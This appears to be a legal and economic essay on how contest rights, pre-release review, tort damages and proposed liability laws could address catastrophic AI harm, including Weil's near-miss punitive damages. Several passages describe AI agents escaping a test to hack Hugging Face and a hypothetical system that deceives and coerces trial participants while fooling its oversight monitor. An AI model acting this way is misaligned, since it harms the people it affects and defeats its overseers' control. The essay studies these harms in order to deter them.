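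*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned people in New York City whose welfare payments officials had stopped or planned to stop. They could object in writing beforehand and get a full hearing afterwards, and anyone who won that hearing received the money that had been wrongly withheld. The Supreme Court found this inadequate and required a hearing before the cut, at which recipients could speak, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The justices reasoned that stopping welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and that somebody searching for food and rent is in a poor position to fight a welfare office. Losing the payments thus weakened a person's ability to contest the loss, and a catastrophe would pose the same problem for a whole society.

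Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. George Eldridge had seen the reasons and replied in writing, and he could recover everything owed if he won later. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the majority expected most recipients to have something else to live on. Back payment was available in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The deciding factor was what would probably happen to recipients while they waited. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture during the wait.

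*Mathews* also gave courts a test that they still use. Judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. In simplified form, an extra procedure is worth having when

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a wrong decision, L is the loss that a wrong decision causes and C is the cost of the procedure. If a hearing would prevent one wrongful cut in ten, and each such cut does 2,000 dollars of damage, it is worth up to 200 dollars per case. Back-payment lowers L, because only the harm during the wait remains. The Court did not reduce its test to a formula, and some interests, such as being heard at all, are difficult to express in money.

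An execution is the extreme case, because winning later would be useless to the prisoner. In *Lonchar v. Thomas* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge who cannot resolve a prisoner's first federal petition before the execution date must postpone the execution. This rule does not cover every late request for a postponement. *Hill v. McDonough* (2006) confirmed that prisoners have no automatic right to one and that judges may count unnecessary delay against them.

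The European Court of Human Rights has developed a clearer rule for people facing deportation. An appeal has "suspensive effect" when the authorities must wait for the decision before acting. In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), police had summoned Slovak Roma families to a station on the pretext of completing their asylum files, detained them and flown them out within days. The families could have asked a court for an urgent suspension, but the government did not have to wait for the court's answer. The judges held that an effective remedy must be able to prevent measures "whose effects are potentially irreversible".

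*Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) concerned an Eritrean asylum seeker whom France had refused to admit at a Paris airport. He too could apply to an urgent-applications judge, but applying would not by itself stop his removal. The court ruled that when someone has substantial grounds to fear torture or similar treatment, an appeal must automatically suspend the removal. It reasoned that the harm would be irreversible if the fear proved justified.

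In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), officials in French Guiana deported a Brazilian man less than an hour after he had asked a court to stop them. He was defending his family life there and did not claim a risk of torture. The European Court of Human Rights said that in such a case the appeal need not suspend removal automatically, but the person must have a real chance of a hearing first. The man later returned and obtained a residence permit, so his separation from his family proved partly reversible. In *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the Grand Chamber also limited *Čonka*, holding that automatic suspension is not required for people who allege no risk of death or ill-treatment in the country of return.

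Judges can be wrong about which harms can be undone. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that deportation is not always an irreparable harm, partly because people who won their appeals could come back. The government had assured the Court that it helped these people return. Three years later, it told the Court in a letter that it was not confident this process had worked as consistently as its brief had implied.

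### What contest rights do well, and what a catastrophe removes

Contest rights were designed to let people challenge individual decisions, not to prevent catastrophes. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modeled on due process. They observe that American proposals at the time mostly concerned rules set in advance for whole systems, and they want the individual right in addition to such rules. The right can expose errors that those rules cannot. An auditor who finds that a system is 99% accurate has not found the man left without a job by a mistyped tax number, but the man knows at once that he has no job and can challenge the decision.

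Even there, an individual victory may help only one person. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated averaging of annual income to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the method had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method on everybody else until late 2019. It then refunded more than 700 million Australian dollars, which was a slow but real remedy for most people. A royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, and for those two men the remedy came too late.

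Before a catastrophic AI failure harms anyone, people have no individual decision to contest. A developer that begins a training run or publishes a model's weights has not made a decision about any particular person, so nobody has a record to correct and Article 22(3) does not apply, even while courts and regulators are working normally. American due process has a similar gap. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court refused an individual hearing to a Denver property owner when officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. The justices reasoned that when a measure affects so many people alike, their protection lies in their political power over those who make it. Due process also binds governments, while most frontier developers are private companies.

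The deadlines no longer fit once the failure is under way. One month is a reasonable time to check a payroll record, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took about two days, and the Australian government took twelve weeks to learn of the access to its Medicare portal. A reviewer might fully agree with the complaint of a person made ill by a pathogen somebody had released, but would have nothing to reverse. Loss of control or extinction would leave even less of the procedure in place.

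### What review before a training run or release would need

The deportation cases suggest holding the review before the harm occurs. A developer would announce a dangerous step before taking it, and an objection would delay the step until an independent reviewer had ruled. Colorado has proposed a mild version of this for individuals. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that draft rules from October would make a company pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrects the data. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts also makes stopping the default, but the company reviews itself.

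For a training run or a release, someone would first have to decide who may object. Since the risk falls on everyone, the review cannot depend on an objection from an individual victim. A legislature could let a public advocate or a regulator object, or it could require the review whether or not anyone objects, as with the British police decisions. A mandatory review would be an advance duty, close to a license, rather than a contest right.

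The pause would also have to be automatic. French Guiana's officials needed less than an hour to make a pending application pointless, and a company can publish a model's weights about as quickly. A right to ask a court for a suspension would be enough only if the company had to wait for the ruling, though a court order against a particular developer might also pause a release in time.

Timing a review is harder for training than for release. Before a run begins there is no model to examine, so a reviewer could judge only the plan, the security and the results of earlier models. During the run, the reviewer could test saved versions of the model. Reviews would have to come at several points, including before the developer lets agents run code in its own tests. The July attack came from such a test, so a single review before public release would have missed it.

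Comparing the losses seems to favor waiting. Developers can normally save a training run and resume it, so a mistaken pause mostly wastes machine capacity, salaries and time, much of which money could replace. Nobody can recall published weights. But some delays also do lasting damage. If a new version closes a security hole that criminals are already using, holding it back for three months may hurt people. Colorado's old exception for life and safety rested on this reasoning. A workable procedure would need an exception for urgent repairs, though developers would then have a reason to describe every release as one. A reviewer would also need a short deadline and a way to dismiss weak objections, or a competitor could stall a rival indefinitely. The European court's rule, for example, covers only claims that a person can plausibly support.

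The *Mathews* test raises a more serious difficulty when L is human extinction, because almost any reduction in the probability of a mistake would then justify almost any procedure, including ones that do little good. But if the reviewer cannot tell a dangerous run from a safe one, Δp is zero and the review does no good, however large the loss. In a welfare hearing, the recipient improves the decision because she knows things about her life that the official does not. With a training run, the developer has nearly all of the knowledge, so an outside reviewer could improve the decision only with access to the model, the test results and the logs, and with enough skill to find what the developer's staff had missed.

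## How damages are meant to prevent harm, and where a catastrophe breaks the chain

A lawsuit for damages requires less of outsiders than a review before a training run, because nobody has to inspect the model in advance. The prospect of paying damages pushes the developer to look for dangers itself, using knowledge that no reviewer has. This threat does not require a new law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law, under which people sue those who injured them, already covers frontier developers. It obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

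But the threat of damages works only if the company believes that someone could bring a claim, win it and collect the money. Anything that would stop a claim after a catastrophe therefore also weakens the company's reason to prevent the catastrophe.

### What a claimant needs

The table shows whether the seven things a damages claim needs would be present in three hypothetical cases. In the first, AI agents escape from a developer's test and damage computers at thousands of companies, which lose $20 billion in total. In the second, a criminal uses a model to engineer a pathogen that kills five million people in forty countries. In the third, AI systems spread to machines that nobody can find or switch off, and humans cannot regain control.

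| What a claim needs | Cyberattack | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living claimant | Yes, the companies | Yes, survivors and relatives of the dead | Nobody, if everyone dies; otherwise almost everyone |
| An injury the law recognizes | Yes for damaged property, often no for lost income alone | Yes, death and illness | Only for individual injuries, not for the loss of control itself |
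| Proof of cause | Possible with the developer's logs | Difficult, since a criminal stands between the model and the deaths | Perhaps obvious in outline, but the records may be out of reach |
| A liable defendant | Probably the developer | Uncertain | The developer, if it still exists |
| Enough money | Yes, if the developer is rich | No | No |
| A working court | Yes | Probably, after delays | Perhaps not, or not one that anyone obeys |
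| Time | Years, which companies can usually survive | Years, while the disease may still be spreading | A ruling would come too late to matter |

A claim over the cyberattack could succeed on most of these points, but it is weakest on the type of injury. Tort law protects bodies and property most strongly, and American courts often reject negligence claims for lost income when the defendant did not damage the claimant's property. A shop that could not take card payments for a month because its bank's computers failed might recover nothing.

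A widow suing the developer after the pandemic would have to show that her husband died of the engineered pathogen, that the criminal had used this developer's model, and that he would not have succeeded without it. A court would then have to decide whether the developer should pay for somebody else's crime. American courts tend to excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies would struggle to argue this, since many of them publicly acknowledge that criminals could misuse their models. Yet some courts have protected gun makers even against claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be socially undesirable. Each American state has its own tort law, so the widow's chances might depend on where she sued. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous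 or indeterminate liability unfair.

After a loss of control, the main injury would be people's loss of the power to decide what happens to them, and no court awards damages for that. Someone whose house burned down because of an AI system's actions would have a recognized injury, but to collect damages she would still need a developer with money left and officials who carry out court orders.

Lawsuits are slow even in ordinary cases. In recent years, the median wait from filing a federal civil case to its trial has been roughly three years, not counting appeals, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort claim often takes several years, or even decades, to reach final judgment. Most viable claims settle before then, which gets money to the claimant sooner but leaves no ruling for other developers to learn from. By the time a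 court decides whether a developer handled a model carelessly, the developer has probably replaced that model several times.

### What a company will spend to avoid paying

A more basic problem is that damages can deter too little when people can cause more harm than they can pay for, even if courts work perfectly and every victim sues. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. A court can order him to pay the full amount, but he can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than he would to avoid a loss of $30,000.

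In his model, *x* is what a company spends on precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the harm if the accident happens. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a company with assets *A* chooses the *x* that minimizes its own expected cost:

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

The term min(L, A) is the smaller of the harm, L, and the company's assets, A. If the company could pay for the whole harm, the two expressions are the same, and it spends what would be best for society on precaution. If the harm exceeds its assets, it ignores the excess and stops spending when another dollar of precaution would save it only a dollar of expected payments. If the harm is twenty times its assets, another dollar at that point would still prevent about twenty dollars of expected harm.

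In an example with invented numbers, a developer with $500 billion in assets could spend $5 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society (0.5% of $10 trillion), ten times what it costs. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the precaution is worth only $2.5 billion to the developer (0.5% of $500 billion), half what it costs. If the developer considers only money, it will not take the precaution.

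The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had $1 trillion that courts could still seize after the disaster. A few companies have a market value that high, but much of it rests on investors' hopes for future profits and could vanish on the day of the catastrophe.

The developer may also never have to pay, because victims cannot trace the harm, because a court rejects their claims or because nobody is left to sue. Shavell's model leaves this possibility out, but it is easy to add. If *q* is the chance that the company actually has to pay, its expected cost becomes

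x + p(x) × q × min(L, A)

If *q* is one half, the precaution is worth only $1.25 billion to the developer, which would need $2 trillion in assets for buying it to make financial sense. A larger catastrophe is also likely to lower *q*, because the events that cause enormous harm also kill claimants, destroy records and close courts. After a loss of control, *q* might be close to zero. Insurance could in principle make up for a developer's limited assets, but not for a low *q*, because an insurer does not pay if nobody can bring a claim.

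Shavell also found that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages, so it gains more from taking precautions. Suppose that victims are certain to sue and that a court would find a developer negligent only if it skipped the $5 billion precaution. The next table gives the expected cost of each choice, in billions of dollars, to developers of different sizes.

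| Developer's assets | Strict liability: buys precaution | Strict liability: does not | Negligence: buys precaution | Negligence: does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Declines under both rules |
| $500 billion | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Declines under strict liability, indifferent under negligence |
| $600 billion | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Declines under strict liability, buys under negligence |
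| $1.2 trillion | 11 | 12 | 5 | 12 | Buys under both rules |

Negligence therefore halves the assets a developer needs for the precaution to make financial sense, from $1 trillion to $500 billion. Developers with less still omit it, as Shavell's general result predicts.

This advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care would have been. Engineers largely agree on how to store explosives, but they agree much less on how to contain an AI agent that can get onto the internet on its own. A developer might omit a precaution because it expects no jury would ever hear about it. Negligence also leaves companies free to do things that are too dangerous even when done carefully. In the example, a developer that bought the precaution would still impose $50 billion of expected harm on everyone else, and under negligence it would pay none of it. If the model were worth $20 billion to the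 developer and nothing to anyone else, society would be better off without it, but the $500 billion developer would go ahead under either rule.

In this model, a company can lose only money. A catastrophe that killed the developer's staff and their families would be worse for them than bankruptcy, and that danger probably makes them more careful even without the threat of damages. But people usually care more about the danger to themselves and their families than about the danger to billions of strangers, and an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think that holding back would save nobody.

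Shavell discusses several ways to deal with companies that cannot pay, including compulsory insurance and direct safety regulation. A legislature could also require a minimum level of assets, but this may shut out companies that could safely take part. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude owners who have less than that but would willingly pay the $100,000. For frontier AI, the minimum would either be too low to cover a catastrophe or high enough to exclude every company, since none has $10 trillion.

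Courts could also extend liability to others that have money and can influence the company, such as its parent company. Criminal penalties are another possibility, because the threat of prison can still influence an executive whose company has nothing left to lose. Prosecutors can use that threat even against the managers of a bankrupt company, but, like claimants, they need a working court.

### Whether existing law is strong enough

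Van der Merwe and colleagues also list limits of tort law that are unrelated to the size of the harm. Tort law deals poorly with damage to elections or to the quality of public information, which is hard to treat as an injury to one person. When a harm is spread thinly across many victims in different places, few of them have enough at stake to sue. Judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer was careful, and the experts who could advise them often have close ties to the companies. Liability, especially strict liability, can also discourage useful work, because a developer pays for the harm its models do but does not collect all the benefits.

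The article also describes a problem economists call the winner's curse. Suppose that five developers have equally dangerous models and estimate the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The developer that estimated 1% is the most likely to release its model, and if the true chance is 3%, it has underestimated the danger by a factor of three. The threat of a lawsuit affects each developer only through its own estimate of the danger, so it restrains the most optimistic developer least.

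Negligence law can also make a developer reluctant to investigate. If it tests a model for dangerous abilities and records the results, the record may later help a claimant prove that the developer knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could require such tests or have courts count them in the developer's favor. They want both regulation and tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

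Others reply that the law is already strong and mainly needs to be used. In early October 2026, The Indian Express republished a New York Times report on an unlikely group who agree that AI companies are liable for what their systems do. The group includes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, White House adviser David Sacks, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". The law professor Woodrow Hartzog sees a possibility of massive civil and criminal liability, depending on the facts.

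This view was already being tested in California, where a nonprofit sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law over the July attack on Hugging Face, and the attorney general subpoenaed the company. Legal experts told the Times that when agents hack another company during a developer's own tests, it is fairly clear who is responsible. The Times also reported that OpenAI ignored concerns its employees had raised about the security of its testing. If so, a claimant could use those warnings to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the harm.

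Doubts about liability grow as AI systems act more independently. Catherine Sharkey, an expert on liability at New York University, thinks courts could easily handle an AI-powered medical device that injures a patient, but that fully independent agents will force many legal doctrines to change. Ryan Calo, who studies autonomous systems, points out that a court may not find negligence if a model shows a harmful behavior for the first time, because nobody could have foreseen it. Prosecutors may also be unable to show that anybody intended the harm. He fears there could be "victims without perpetrators". It is also less clear who is liable when a developer has published a model for anyone to change.

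For incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, the reply is convincing. The victim survived, the developer has logs and money, and courts can hear the case. Lawsuits over such incidents could also reduce the danger of larger ones, because some precautions guard against both. For example, a developer that improves its test environments to avoid paying for break-ins also makes it harder for a more capable system to escape. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the length and cost of litigation can frighten companies into taking care.

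But this benefit covers only precautions that are already worth taking to prevent smaller incidents. If a measure would help only against an engineered pandemic, ordinary lawsuits give a developer no reason to pay for it, unless courts can impose a larger penalty for a near miss. Hartzog told the Times that he could envision a "firm-busting case", though there has not been one yet. Such a case would raise Shavell's problem, because a company that would already be bankrupted by the damages loses nothing more if the harm is greater.

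### Proposals to make American developers pay

The attack on Hugging Face renewed interest in strict liability. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes using an existing American doctrine that generally imposes strict liability on anyone who carries out an activity that stays seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. His examples include blasting with dynamite, which sometimes throws debris where nobody expected it. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, thinks this would spare juries from deciphering AI research to decide what counts as careful testing. The company hosting a model and the user running it might each be liable for the full damages.

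Courts may not accept this. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine traditionally concerns injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely extend it to new activities and usually stop applying it to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. The doctrine would therefore suit an escape from a developer's own test better than the misuse of a model that customers already have. Porcaro also says his proposal does not address existential risk.

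Members of Congress have drafted several liability laws. In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn published a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that combined many proposals. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), the draft would let people sue developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty, including over financial and psychological harm. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

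Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, argued for liability at a hearing on September 30. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants to apply the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" to AI companies. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for strict developer liability at the hearing. The bill that followed is milder. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by October 1 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents.

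Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the existing federal law against hacking. A developer would be liable both civilly and criminally if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is close to negligence, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for attacks that got past them. On Shavell's analysis, that may be an advantage against companies that cannot pay in full. The bill also carries the threat of prison, which Murphy emphasized. But it covers only hacking, so it would not help the widow in the pandemic case.

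Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer would be liable when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, and people could still sue under state law (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). This would partly solve Calo's problem, because the claimant could point to what the system did even when no human had planned it.

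None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but National Law Review expects President Trump's veto and the Senate's 60-vote threshold for most bills to stop many of them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes passage as difficult.

### Strict liability in Europe

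The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It also removes earlier financial caps on liability, although a company still cannot pay more than it has.

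Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes several rules that address the difficulties of proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective until the company shows otherwise. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

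The directive's limits matter more for the three cases. Only natural persons can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The model that did most of the damage there was a research model without customers, and the directive probably does not cover a product that its maker has neither marketed nor put into service. Free and open-source software is also exempt when developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive keeps a "development risks" defense, with some room for national exceptions. This defense protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could try to use it when a model misbehaves in a way that no model had before.

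The directive also depends on national laws, which have been slow to appear. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its law. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled other gaps, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to extend strict product liability to software and AI, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

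### A shield for the largest harms

By contrast, a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham of Illinois introduced in February 2026 would protect frontier developers from liability for what it calls critical harms. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* puts the threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the protection would apply if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, or through certain agreements with a federal agency. The bill would cover companies whose models used more than 10^26 computing operations in training or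 cost more than $100 million in computing. According to an April 2026 WIRED report that SoylentNews reproduced in part, critical harms would include a criminal's use of a model to make a biological weapon.

With the shield, a developer's payment would no longer rise with the harm it caused. A developer that carelessly caused $900 million in property damage could still have to pay for it, but one that caused $1.1 billion through the same carelessness would owe nothing if it had published its documents. The shield would matter less for a $10 trillion catastrophe, since no developer could pay more than a small part of the damages anyway. It would matter most for harms between $1 billion and the developer's total assets. Without the shield, a developer could pay for these in full, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to take nearly as much care as society would want.

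OpenAI told CBS News that it supported the bill and had worked with other states towards a consistent framework that reduces risk. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a different Illinois bill that would require independent audits. The liability shield did not pass, and the state Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

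### A defendant that may be unable to pay

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots imitating fictional characters and celebrities, is a small-scale example of a company that faced legal claims while running out of money. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). In 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of Character.AI's chatbots, died by suicide. Other families later sued too, as did Kentucky and Pennsylvania in 2026. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

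Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that Character.AI estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of spending on computing and staff. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's technology. Character.AI said it hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together through the bankruptcy process. Claimants who have not settled will probably have to share whatever is left with the company's other creditors.

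The lawsuits were not the only cause of the bankruptcy, and the families who sued earliest may have done better. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of their cases in early 2026. Google had licensed the startup's technology and hired its founders, and it can pay far more than Character.AI could. This is roughly what Shavell suggested when he proposed extending liability to a richer company connected to the one that caused the harm. It works as long as the richer company can cover the loss, and no company could cover a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars.

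## Making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened

Damages don't work for a catastrophe because the developer cannot pay enough and there may be nobody left to collect. Courts could avoid both problems by making the developer pay earlier, after a smaller accident that it can afford and that shows how dangerous its system was. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in a 2023 blog post and called it "foom liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, developed a more detailed version in 2024.

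"Foom" is slang for the idea that an AI system might improve itself so quickly that nobody can control it. Hanson reasoned that for every disaster of this kind there are probably many near misses, in which a system tries to hide its actions or seize control and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would try hard to avoid them, and much of that effort would also help prevent the disaster.

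Hanson would set the extra damages by a formula. He lists eight warning features, including self-improvement, deliberate deception and careless monitoring by the owner, and each one that contributed to the harm multiplies the damages. In simplified form,

D = H × F^N

where H is the harm, F is a fixed factor greater than one and N is the number of features present. Suppose that the harm is $10 million and five features are present. If F is 2, the developer owes $320 million, and if F is 3, it owes $2.43 billion.

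Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary because it gives every feature the same weight and treats each as either present or absent. A jury would have to decide whether a system that had partly improved itself counts as self-improving, and if F is 3, a yes would triple the damages. Weil prefers to have juries estimate the danger itself, even though this is harder.

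### Weil's rule step by step

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) claims that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes imposing the liability for those catastrophes earlier, through punitive damages in cases where compensation is possible.

His example is in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues. An AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough participants honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, hides this from the humans in charge and fools a second AI system whose job is to monitor it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. Under Weil's rule, the case would go roughly as follows:

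1. The participants prove their losses and win ordinary compensation.
2. The jury decides whether the way the system failed shows that it could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate or insure.
3. The jury estimates how likely that catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done on average, and multiplies the two.
4. The jury considers how far the precautions that would have prevented the actual harm would also have reduced the larger danger. The more they overlap, the more of the sum from step 3 it adds to the award.
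5. The participants share the addition.

In his example, 100 participants each lose $100,000, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Expected catastrophic harm: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Addition per participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

Each participant therefore receives $20.1 million, and the developer pays $2.01 billion in total, more than 99% of it for a harm that never happened.

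The probability in step 3 is the one the developer should have estimated when it deployed the system. In hindsight the probability is zero, because by the time of the trial everybody knows the system did not cause a catastrophe. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, or it would not have deployed it. Weil argues that a developer who was wrong about that could not have been confident that the failure would be small, because the system might have kept its deception hidden until it could do more damage. The way the system failed is evidence of what the developer should have known, though Weil told AXRP that juries should take care not to read too much into it.

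The jury also needs to know which harms are too large to count as insurable. Weil believes that insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proves it can buy more coverage. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary damages for harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

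Step 4 matters because the extra damages give developers a reason to prevent whatever triggers them, and developers can often do that easily without making a catastrophe less likely. In the clinical trial, the developer could have stopped the system from contacting patients, which would have protected them without making the system more honest. Or it could have built a monitor that catches deception, which would have helped prevent both the harm to patients and a catastrophe. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose because it is bad at arithmetic, fixing the arithmetic does little to prevent a catastrophe, so the jury should award little or nothing in extra damages, however serious the patient's injury.

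Weil would combine the rule with strict liability, because negligence cases examine only some of a company's choices. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably not consider whether a developer should have built a particular kind of system at all.

### What American courts allow

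American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is roughly a conscious disregard of a serious danger. A developer would not owe them if it made an ordinary mistake, or if it was strictly liable without having made one. Weil expects that plaintiffs could rarely prove recklessness in AI cases.

The second limit comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had handled a customer's claim in bad faith, where compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, though it left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small financial loss. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, each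 participant could get at most $900,000 in punitive damages and all of them together $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion expected harm. The developer would face the full $2 billion only if the participants had lost about $222 million, so the cap would weaken the rule most when the near miss did little damage.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a more basic obstacle. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, although it may consider their harm when judging how bad the company's conduct was. Almost none of the people whom Weil's imagined catastrophe would have hurt are parties to the participants' lawsuit.

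The Court has let juries consider harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris* the Court said that this potential harm must be to the plaintiff. A participant might argue that the catastrophe could have killed her. If a court valued her life at $10 million and multiplied that by a 0.2% chance of death, her potential harm would be $20,000, which would barely change the ratio of punitive damages to harm. If it counted the full $10 million, the ratio for a $20 million award would be about two to one. However, the main opinion in *TXO* refers to harm "likely to result", and a death with a 0.2% chance of happening is not likely.

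The reasoning in *Philip Morris* arguably applies less well here. The Court worried that a company cannot defend itself against absent victims, some of whom might have known that smoking was dangerous. A developer, though, could use its own experts and records at trial to dispute the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Judges might accept that distinction, but those in lower courts would have to work around the Supreme Court's plain words.

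AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that courts had not adopted a similar argument by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. Decades earlier, they had argued that courts should use punitive damages to make up for the cases that victims never bring. If only one victim in four sues, each award should be four times the harm. Like Weil's argument, theirs does not depend on malice. Weil agreed that courts are unlikely to follow his advice, partly because many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval.

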